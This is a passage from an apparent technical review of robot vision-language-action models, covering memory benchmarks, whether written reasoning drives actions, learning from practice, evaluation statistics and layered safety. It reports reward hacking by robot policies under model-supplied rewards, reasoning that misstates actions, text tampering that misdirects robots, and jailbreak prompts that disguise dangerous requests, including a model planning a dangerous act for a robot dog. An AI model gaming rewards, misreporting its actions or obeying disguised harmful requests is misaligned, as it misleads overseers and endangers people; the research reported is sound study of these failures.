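*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares text, image and latent memory by adding each to π0.5 and testing it on 16 simulated tasks. For text memory, a separate vision-language model uses the current image and the earlier subtasks to write the next subtask, including the object's position in the image. Image memory keeps tokens from frames spread evenly over the past. Latent memory compresses the past into vectors or parameters of a fixed size and updates them as the robot works. The table shows the best version of each.

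| Memory | Counting | Tracking hidden objects | Identifying the right object | Copying a movement | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Text | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% | 32.7% |
| Images | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Latent | 36.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 22.3% |
| People | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

The people watched videos and chose the next step from a list, and a planner carried it out perfectly. Their scores therefore measure memory and judgment but not skill at moving an arm.

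Text did badly mainly because the model wrote the wrong text. When Dai and colleagues supplied the correct subtasks and positions from the simulator, success rose to 84.1%. Text still worked poorly for precise movement, and even with correct subtasks, the robot inserted a peg as demonstrated only 15.6% of the time.

Images worked best for copying a movement, because a phrase such as "move in a curve" leaves out most of the path. On a real robot, the image version reproduced a drawn pattern in eight of ten trials and the text version in two. The text version did better at putting a given number of fruits in a container, succeeding nine times while the image version succeeded six times.

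The low score of latent memory may be due more to the training than to the idea. Dai and colleagues added small recurrent layers to a finished model, and they attribute the results to unstable training. They also trained these versions with smaller batches because the versions needed more computer memory. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) instead pretrains a latent memory encoder separately before training it together with the policy.

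### Counting button presses

*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines how much memory a task needs as the smallest number of past observations a policy must have to act optimally. A robot that has to return a block to its original place needs one past observation, the image showing where the block started. A robot that has to press a button a certain number of times needs more, because the button looks almost the same after every press. The benchmark has nine such tasks for two simulated arms. On average, π0.5 succeeded 10.4% of the time and Mem-0, the paper's own policy, succeeded 42.0%.

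Mem-0 has several memories, one of which stores the first image of the current subtask. On tasks that need a single past observation, removing this memory cut average success from 52.8% to 26.8%. But in a task where the robot covers blocks and then uncovers them in a certain order, removing it raised success from 68% to 92%. Another memory already held the completed subtasks, so the image added no new information and made the policy rely on an outdated view of the scene.

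Every policy in the original study scored zero on Press Button, a task in which the robot has to press two buttons the number of times indicated by the displayed digits and then confirm. Mem-0 updates its record when a classifier detects the end of a subtask, but a press changes the image too little for the classifier to detect.

Lu and colleagues avoid the classifier. Their policies write a subtask for every plan of 32 actions and add it to a ledger, a written record that all later passes of the model receive as input. No Reasoning, which has no ledger, succeeded 7.7% of the time on Press Button. Explicit Reasoning reached 73.3% and TacitVLA 74.3%. TacitVLA writes each entry after it has computed the action, while the robot is moving, so its delay is

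T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_exec is the time the robot takes to carry out the action. An entry takes 66 milliseconds to write and the movement lasts about seven seconds, so the ledger causes no delay.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the ledger, because No Reasoning lacks both the ledger and the training on text. The ledger is the more likely cause, since the count is recorded nowhere else. On three other RMBench tasks, the versions were within a percentage point of each other. No Reasoning found the right order of blocks by trial and error 94.3% of the time, though this task supposedly needs several memories. It had only the first image of the episode and one slightly older image to go by. It may have tried the orders in a fixed sequence, so that the current arrangement showed which one to try next.

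Torne and colleagues found that lists work badly because entries repeat. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem on RoboMME by deleting any entry in their plain ledger that repeats the one before it. However, the ledger records what the robot attempted, not whether the attempt succeeded. In every episode in which TacitVLA failed at Press Button, the ledger listed the right number of presses, but the robot had not actually pressed the buttons the right number of times.

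### Whether the stated reasoning explains the movement

A robot model's written reasoning can improve its actions even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Researchers can test for faithfulness by changing the reasoning text while keeping the images the same; if the robot's movement doesn't change, the text didn't determine it.

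The effect of a robot's written reasoning depends on what the text is about. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) swapped the names of objects in both the instructions and the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms. Supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the swap. Wrong reasoning did the most harm in tasks where only language determines the goal.

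In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues corrected other kinds of statement in the same model, with little effect. DeepThinkVLA sometimes writes that it has grasped an object when it hasn't. The researchers raised the share of correct statements about the grasp from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed. The two findings are compatible because an image can show whether the gripper holds the cream cheese, so the action module can ignore a false statement about it, but no image shows which object the user wants.

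Their method, TRUST, uses a second model to estimate, while the policy is still writing, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate is too low, the program changes the probability of each possible next token w:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

g(w) is the estimated log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the reasoning will be correct if w comes next, ḡ is the average over the ten likeliest tokens, and β sets the strength. With the β of 15 that Karnik and colleagues used for driving, a token with an estimated 52.5% chance of leading to correct reasoning becomes about 4.5 times as likely as an equally probable one with a 50% chance.

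For Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, better reasoning did lead to better driving. In one example, the model was turning left on a yellow arrow but planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green. With corrected reasoning text, it slowed down. TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut collisions by 30.4% in 300 difficult scenes. The researchers chose scenes in which the original policy had strayed far from the recorded route, which favors any alternative. But TRUST also did better than generating four reasoning texts and using the highest-rated one.

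In other driving models, the reasoning seems to have little effect on the planned route. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted texts that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned routes were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent movement. But *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that replacing the reasoning text changed the decisions of a model that writes its reasoning before its decision. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) describes a robot that reached for the wrong place when its reasoning gave the wrong location. Whether reasoning affects actions therefore has to be tested for each model, and probably for each kind of statement in the reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an important object from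 the image and checks whether the reasoning and the route change together.

Foutter and colleagues inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its route did in 15.4%, but both were appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6%. In one scene, its reasoning was to yield to a cyclist, but its route did not slow down. They trained another model with a reward for reasoning that fits the scene, the stated plan and the route. This model responded consistently in 7.6% of cases, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, but this is about five scenes instead of three. On ordinary driving data from Germany, its reasoning was fully consistent in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate routes, but its route error was about 4% higher.

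Developers can also enforce consistency between a robot's plan and its actions while it acts. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the problem as a gap between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. Karnik and colleagues describe its method as keeping the plan fixed and selecting, from several possible actions, one that follows the plan.

A design like TacitVLA gives up this use of the text. It can still write its reasoning while the robot moves, and someone could read it afterward, but the text can't influence the movement it accompanies. A monitor such as TRUST could flag a mistake in the text, but correcting it wouldn't stop the arm. Later actions do depend on the ledger, so if a button press fails, a person could in principle correct the entry and have the robot press again. Someone could also misuse that access, since *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* shows that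 false text can misdirect a robot.

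## Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy trained only on demonstrations rarely works faster than the people who steered the robot, and its small mistakes lead to situations that they never demonstrated. Physical Intelligence points out in *π\*0.6* that imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time. Training the robot to copy its own attempts wouldn't help, because it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

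### Why practice costs robots more

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. They can run thousands of attempts at once, and a wrong answer uses up only computing time.

A robot's attempt takes as long as the task. Physical Intelligence allowed ten minutes for assembling a cardboard box, and one round of practice included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human help. If every attempt had taken the full ten minutes, the round would have taken 160 robot-hours, or more than two days of nonstop work for three robots. Someone also has to put out a new box each time. *RL Token* (2026) adds that failures wear out the hardware, and that a robot often has to improve within a few hours of practice.

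The usual algorithms also suit robots less well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for language models, raises or lowers the probability of each chosen token according to the reward. A language model outputs these probabilities directly, but with a flow-matching policy, the probability of a generated movement is hard to compute. PPO also works best with new attempts after every few training steps, which real robots can't supply.

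### How π\*0.6 learns from practice

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, starts with a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an experienced operator takes over to correct a mistake.

The next step is to work out which actions caused the outcome, which researchers call credit assignment. If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter into the machine. The grasp was the mistake, not the insertion. To find such mistakes, the company trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The reward at each time step is:

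- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- −C at the end of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

The value V of a situation is the expected sum of the rewards still to come. If success is certain, a value of −1,000 means about 1,000 steps remain. A risk of failure lowers the value further.

The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. *π\*0.6* calculates it over 50 steps, or one second:

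A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value is −1,000 just before the robot grasps the portafilter. If the value is −900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If a crooked grasp instead lowers the value to −1,200, the advantage is −250, so the grasp counts as bad even though the insertion hasn't begun.

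A program labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts qualifies. Human corrections always count as positive. The developers then train the policy on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in the prompt. When the robot is operating, the prompt always contains the positive label. π0.7's quality labels work in much the same way, except that people assign them.

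Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight in 20% of cases, and 80% of the straight grasps but only 30% of the crooked ones receive a positive label. Positive labels then make up 40% of the total (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), and straight grasps make up 40% of the positive ones (0.16 / 0.40). A policy prompted with the positive label grasps the portafilter straight twice as often as before. Guidance can strengthen the effect:

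π_new(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · (π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o))ᵝ

The share of straight grasps is 40% with β = 1 and 64% with β = 2. Physical Intelligence uses β = 1 by default because high values can make the movements too aggressive.

The robot then practices with the new policy, and the cycle repeats. In each round, the developers start again from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected so far, which keeps the policy from drifting.

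### Faster work and fewer failures

The table compares the results with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

| Task | Practice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, no corrections | Throughput rose by 50% |
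| Boxes | Two rounds of 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled |

The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

The T-shirt result is the best evidence that practice alone helps, because the other tasks also used human corrections, which are a kind of demonstration. Corrections had become hard to give on the T-shirt task because the robot was almost as fast as the expert operators. The improvement also depended on the algorithm, since the policy hardly improved when the developers trained it on the same data with PPO.

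RECAP still needs people to judge attempts, reset the scene and step in. The robot also explores little, mostly trying variations on what it already does. Physical Intelligence's customers don't yet routinely train robots this way. In October 2026, the company said outside developers improve its models by collecting demonstrations, training, testing the robot and using its failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

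### From specialists to one general model

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task. Ai and colleagues added to π0.7's training data the attempts that these specialists had recorded during their own training. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the behavior of others. Without fine-tuning for the tasks, π0.7 matched the specialists on espresso, boxes and laundry, with higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. On jobs such as slicing a zucchini and turning a shirt inside out, it also came close to specialists trained only on demonstrations.

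π0.7 did worse on these tasks without the quality labels or the recordings of earlier models. Those recordings included attempts by weaker models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the specialists' practice contributed. But it suggests that developers can run the practice once and reuse the recordings to train later models.

### Practice in simulation and in generated video

Practice can take fewer resources if less of the model is trained. *RL Token* keeps the VLA fixed and trains two small networks, one that adjusts the VLA's proposed actions and one that estimates how good they are. *BEE* (2026) describes another method, DSRL, which also leaves the policy unchanged but learns which random noise the policy should start from. The noise can determine which way the arm goes, so DSRL can change the movement by choosing the noise.

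A policy can also practice in a physics simulator or in a video model, which generates the camera images that would follow each action. In a simulator, the policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *WEVO* (2026) compared both options with practice on the real robot, using three tasks in which a robot moves around while handling objects. Practice on the real robot led to an average success rate of 48%, while practice in the video model led to 75% with the best of three algorithms and 52% with another. Both used the same real recordings, but the video model added 480 generated attempts. As training continued, success rose together in the video model and on the real robot. In the simulator, success stayed level on two tasks and fell on the third, so it was a poor guide to real progress. *WEVO* attributes this to differences between simulated and real images.

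A video model also allows a kind of practice that is impossible on hardware. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback*, return the model to an earlier moment of a recorded attempt and try several actions from there. The model generates what follows each action, and a separate network judges whether the task succeeded. If q is the share of an action's continuations that succeed, and q_max is the highest share among the alternatives, the action gets the label

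b = min(5, 1 + ⌊5q / q_max⌋)

where the half brackets mean rounding down. If three of four continuations succeed after one action and one of four after another, the labels are 5 and 2. The policy trains on these labels much as in RECAP, but without a value function.

| Success on a real robot | Removing a block from a tower | Tossing a ball into a bucket | Tabletop curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 48.7% | 23.3% | 48.9% |
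| RECAP | 56.0% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Video model, without going back | 58.7% | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| Video model, going back | 69.3% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

Within eight hours, the robot also beat the average success rate of human players at ball tossing and curling. This took one robot and 48 data-center processors. RECAP also had about the same amount of time on one robot, which is much less practice than Physical Intelligence gave its specialists. The table therefore shows which method does better with little robot time, but it doesn't show which is better overall.

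Video models make errors too. Luo and colleagues give the example of a block that stays upright when it should topple, which would teach the policy that a careless pull works, so they keep training the video model on the robot's latest attempts. Without these updates, the robot succeeded at removing blocks in seven fewer of 150 trials, which could be chance, but the average number of blocks it removed in a row fell from 2.6 to 1.9. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found a larger effect. After practice in a video model trained only on expert recordings, performance stayed the same or declined on two of four real tasks. Practice in a model that followed the robot's actions more faithfully improved performance on all four, and final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with the first model. Expert recordings contain few failures, so a model trained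 on them has little basis for predicting what a clumsy movement will do.

In *GroundedDream* (2026), practice in a video model with corrected physics raised success on real robots by 20 percentage points over training on demonstrations alone, and by 12 points over practice in the uncorrected model. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports an increase in success from 43.4% to 75.1% on four real-world tasks.

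### Pairing a mistake with its correction

The Chinese delivery company Meituan uses the name Rollback for a different method, used on the real robot. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), an operator pauses the robot when it is about to fail, chooses an earlier moment and has the robot retrace its movements to that point. The operator then steers it through the step correctly. Ordinary correction methods discard what the robot did before the operator took over, but Rollback keeps it as an example of what to avoid.

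The policy, trained by a method called CFG-DAgger, learns to produce both kinds of movement. When the robot acts, the program generates a good prediction a₊ and a bad one a₋ from the same noise and combines them:

a = a₋ + 1.25 (a₊ − a₋)

If the bad prediction is to move a plug straight ahead and the good one is to move it 4 millimeters to the right, the robot moves it 5 millimeters to the right, slightly further from the mistake.

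Meituan tested this on plugging in an Ethernet cable, with 30 trials per method. CFG-DAgger succeeded 70% of the time and RECAP 60%, a difference of only three trials. The methods differed more in their progress scores, which give a third of a point each for grasping the cable, passing it to the other hand and inserting it. CFG-DAgger scored 0.90 and RECAP 0.67, which implies that CFG-DAgger's failed attempts usually reached the insertion, while most of RECAP's failed at the grasp. CFG-DAgger also needs no value function, but a person has to watch every attempt and can't undo some mistakes, such as spilled coffee.

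### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

Paying people to judge a robot's attempts is expensive, so researchers have tried using vision-language models to supply the reward. This risks reward hacking, which *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as raising the reward without improving at the task, or while getting worse at it. Language models do this too, but a program can check many of their answers exactly, whereas a robot's reward often depends on camera images that may not show whether a plug is fully in.

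False positives are especially harmful early on, when real successes are rare. If a robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the judge recognizes every success but also accepts 10% of the failures, about two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, a policy learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a vision-language model but never completed the task.

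*RoboReward* (2026) found errors of both kinds in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model gave a 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. It gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, robots failed mainly by reward hacking. These models missed brief events and gave credit when objects were merely close to the right place. SOLE-R1 itself, a model trained to supply rewards, usually recognized failures, but its rewards sometimes varied too little for the robot to learn from them. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

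Luo and colleagues simplify judging by checking only whether a finished attempt succeeded, and they fine-tune the judge for each task on videos that people have labeled. People still have to decide what counts as success. In one test, Physical Intelligence's robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The company counted this as a failure, and after two rounds of practice the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. If the rule had ignored the collar, practice would not have trained the robot to correct this.

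## How success and physical safety are measured

Judging whether a robot folded one shirt properly is fairly easy once people agree on the rules. But comparing two robot models is much harder than comparing two language models, because the robots must make many slow attempts under the same conditions, and someone has to reset the scene after each one.

Test conditions also drift as gripper pads wear down, sunlight moves across the table, and people put cups back in slightly different places. Conditions vary even more between laboratories, which use different cameras, objects and scoring rules. A robot that always completes the first three steps of a four-step task but fails at the fourth scores 75% under a rule that gives partial credit and 0% under a rule that counts only finished tasks.

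### What 20 trials can show

Suppose model A succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and model B in 12 of 20. Their measured success rates, p_A and p_B, are 80% and 60%. With n trials per model, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n) = √(0.008 + 0.012) ≈ 0.14

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference. Here it runs from −8 to +48 percentage points, so A could be far better than B or slightly worse.

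Another way to check is to write the 40 results on cards, 28 successes and 12 failures, shuffle them, and deal two piles of 20. One of the piles will contain at least 16 successes about 30% of the time, so two equally good models could easily produce this result. The trials still provide some evidence for A. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely for each model before the trials, there is now a 91% probability that A is better. That may be enough for someone who has to choose a model today, but not to claim that A's design is superior.

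The number of trials needed per model is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are now the true success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that each attempt takes five minutes, including the reset.

| True success rates | Trials per model | Robot time for both models |
|---|---|---|
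| 80% and 60% | About 80 | 13 hours |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 | 48 hours |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 | 182 hours |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work, and a full comparison usually covers several tasks.

Testing both models on the same 20 starting arrangements of objects can help, because a hard arrangement then affects both. In the most favorable case, A succeeds wherever B does and in four other arrangements. Even this result would not be conclusive, because if the models were equally good, each of these four disagreements would be like a coin toss, and one or the other would win all four 12.5% of the time.

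### Why scores near 98% can mislead

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. LIBERO, the most common simulated test, has four groups of ten tabletop tasks, and developers often report results from 2,000 attempts. But the best policies now succeed about 98% of the time. With 2,000 attempts each, a difference of less than about 0.9 percentage points between two such policies could be due to chance, so LIBERO is now of little use for ranking them.

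The test scenes also closely resemble the training demonstrations. LIBERO-Plus changes the arrangement of objects, the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the image noise, without letting the policies train on these changes. The three policies that Lu and colleagues compared, including TacitVLA, all scored above 98% on LIBERO but only 68–74% on LIBERO-Plus. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

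A high LIBERO score therefore shows that a policy has learned those 40 tasks in familiar scenes, but not that it would find the same bowl if someone moved the camera. An average score on LIBERO-Plus can also hide a serious weakness. If the seven conditions counted equally, a policy that succeeded 95% of the time in six of them and never in the seventh would still score 81%. Neither test can show how a policy performs with real friction or worn grippers.

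### Blind trials and shared tests

Blinding and randomization can remove some of the bias from trials on real robots. An evaluator who knows which model is running may place a cup more carefully for a favorite, or wait longer before declaring a failure, so in a blind trial the evaluator isn't told. Randomizing the order of the models prevents a worn gripper from affecting only the one tested last.

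The Toyota Research Institute used both precautions in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The institute trained multitask policies, which it calls large behavior models, on about 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with single-task policies trained from scratch. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The large models could be fine-tuned for new tasks with a third to a fifth of the data needed to train from scratch. If each real trial took five minutes, those trials alone would take 150 hours, which helps explain why few laboratories test this thoroughly.

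Laboratories can also share the work of evaluation. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions, all using the robot arm and cameras of the DROID project. The evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. Since both policies are tested in the same scene, the laboratories don't have to make their kitchens or tables alike.

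The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every policy a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

If policy A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%, the model predicts that A would beat C in about 84%, even if nobody has compared them directly. Atreya and colleagues collected more than 600 comparisons of seven policies and found that their method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. But a ranking is only relative, so the top policy may still fail at most tasks.

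*RoboDojo* (2026) measures how often a policy succeeds on fixed tasks. It has 42 simulated tasks covering five kinds of ability and 18 real tasks on three types of robot. To make the real trials repeatable, it standardizes the layout, lighting and robot setup. It also provides a public leaderboard and common software for running the policies. On October 9, the Chinese company ROBOTERA (2026) announced that its world-action model VPP2 had taken first place without additional training data. First place doesn't imply reliability, since GPT-6 Astra and the best trained policy both succeeded less than a quarter of the time in the earlier comparison on the simulated tasks. Such low scores leave far more room than LIBERO for telling good policies apart. However, developers can tune their models to fixed tasks, which is harder when evaluators keep inventing new ones, as in RoboArena.

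### Results from factories and other workplaces

The Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. A Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. According to 智东西, Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said that performance improved markedly within a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

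The robot worked autonomously, but according to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the 96% success rate was based on or how fast the line moved. The rate is hard to interpret without these details. For example, if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the range would be 94% to 97%.

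How much human help a robot needs depends partly on its speed. If it handled one bracket every 20 seconds, a 4% failure rate would mean about seven failures an hour. If a vehicle needed ten brackets and the failures were independent, only 66% of the sets would be complete and correct. A factory might tolerate this failure rate if the robot noticed its mistakes and tried again, but not if a worker had to check every container.

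Physical Intelligence's partners use its models in more varied settings, but fewer measurements have been published. Actor has an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a dump truck on a commercial job, with nobody inside the machine. Almond trained its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot itself, after four days of work with Physical Intelligence's online service. These jobs show that outside companies can adapt the models to real work, but Physical Intelligence doesn't give success rates or say how much human help the robots needed. The wheel loader, for instance, could still have a person supervising it from a distance.

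A buyer would find interventions per hour and throughput more useful than a success rate alone. A long run can reveal faults that short trials miss, such as an overheating motor, so the 13 hours π\*0.6 spent making espresso were informative.

### Safety needs several layers

Trials are even less useful for showing that a robot is safe, because serious accidents should be very rare. If a robot has no accidents in n hours, the highest accident rate p that is still plausible follows from

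(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be three injuries per 1,000 hours, or six a year for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. Developers can't rely on testing to find every danger, so they have to design for safety.

They also have to solve several different problems:

| Problem | Example | What can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to do the task at all | Handing a child a hot cup of coffee | A model that understands the request and the scene |
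| Whether the movement will hit something | The arm swings toward someone's face | Distance sensors, path checks and guidance of the movement |
| How hard to push | The gripper squeezes a finger | The motor controller and limits built into the hardware |

A robot can cause a collision while carrying out a harmless request, or move smoothly while handing a knife to a toddler. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard gets through every slice. Semantic safety concerns the meaning of an action, and operational safety depends on how people set up and use the robot.

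Force is the easiest of the three problems to handle without a large model. Many arm controllers push like a spring, with a force F = k(x_target − x), where x is the gripper's position and k is the stiffness. If k is 500 newtons per meter and a VLA mistakenly sets a target 30 centimeters behind a closed cupboard door, the arm would push on the door with 150 newtons. A controller with a force limit could cap this at 50 newtons, whatever the VLA predicted. *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, Google's announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models, says the company's reasoning model can work with safety controllers made for each robot body. Roboticists have long used such controllers to avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep moving robots stable.

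Avoiding people requires a fast reaction. Industrial safety rules specify a minimum distance at which a robot has to begin stopping. In simplified form, it is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b

The distance a robot must keep from an approaching person depends on how fast each is moving, how long the robot takes to react and to stop, and how far it travels while braking. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 meters a second toward a robot that moves at 1 meter a second, takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 15 centimeters while braking. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, the required distance is 0.9 meters. If it takes a full second to react, the distance rises to 3.2 meters, which is more than many kitchens allow.

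This is why a large reasoning model shouldn't be the only thing that stops the robot. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 got better at noticing people nearby and bringing the robot to a safe stop. But Google DeepMind cautions that an earlier version of this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also says it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and it leaves users responsible for operating the robots safely. A conventional sensor that cuts the robot's speed can react faster and more predictably than such a model, though it can't distinguish a child from a chair.

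### Steering movements away from people and obstacles

Another safeguard in Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts the robot's movements while it works. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. If these are relative gains, like the company's figures for dexterity, a rate of, for example, 60% near obstacles would rise to about 80%, and one in five attempts would still fail or be unsafe.

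In a model that uses flow matching, developers can add such guidance without retraining. They define a cost c that rises as the planned movement comes too close to something:

c(A) = Σₜ max(0, D − d(aₜ))²

where d(aₜ) is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle after action aₜ, and D is the desired margin. At each step of generation, the program changes the predicted direction v to

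v − λ∇c

The gradient ∇c is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the plan away from the obstacle. With a margin of 20 centimeters, the correction moves a planned position 15 centimeters from someone's hand farther away and leaves one at 25 centimeters unchanged. The weight λ sets how strongly safety counts against the original plan. This guidance makes a collision less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the plan can outweigh the correction and the cameras may miss the hand, so the robot still needs hard limits on speed and force.

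### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind tests the semantic layer with a series of benchmarks named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories contain three laws for robots. The first, released in 2025, covers the safety consequences of robot actions in everyday situations. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the second version. They started from reports of real injuries and from limits on what a robot may do, then used image and video generators to turn these into realistic scenes that change from safe to dangerous.

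The models have to recognize the risk and decide when to intervene. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the danger of a shock and puts the last moment to step in at 3.5 seconds. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about limits such as the heaviest load a particular robot can lift, and this training made the models better at staying within those limits.

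ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, tests the planner's decisions. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, contains hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as routine tasks.

Google DeepMind reported that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The Chinese outlets present these as scores on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that the company didn't identify the 99.5% that way. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have an 86% chance of getting past Gemini Robotics ER 2 at least once, and a 5% chance with Gemini 4 Argon.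 Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms.

### Whether safety training survives the conversion to action

A chatbot can refuse a request in writing, but a VLA has no way to refuse unless its developers provide one. Its robot data pairs each instruction with a movement that carries it out, and the action expert always has to output some action. It could learn to stay still after a harmful instruction, but only if the training data included such cases. The backbone might still represent the request as harmful without changing what the arm does, much as π0.5 represented the name of the requested object but reached for a different one.

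The best evidence that safety training can survive specialization in robotics comes from models that still output text. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 reports that this planner follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. But those rules concern the content a model generates, so a planner can follow them and still send a robot into danger.

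The simulated tests of Claude models also showed that a language model's safety in conversation carries over poorly when it controls a robot through commands. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes a separate problem, deliberate misuse. In one trial, a language model planned a dangerous act for a commercial robot dog because it treated the request as a creative exercise.

Testing refusal in a VLA requires care because a robot that doesn't carry out a harmful instruction may simply have failed to understand it. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for its smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, lists limited ability with unfamiliar tasks as a known weakness. Researchers would need to pair each harmful instruction with a harmless one that requires the same movement. If the robot completed only the harmless task, that would be evidence of refusal.

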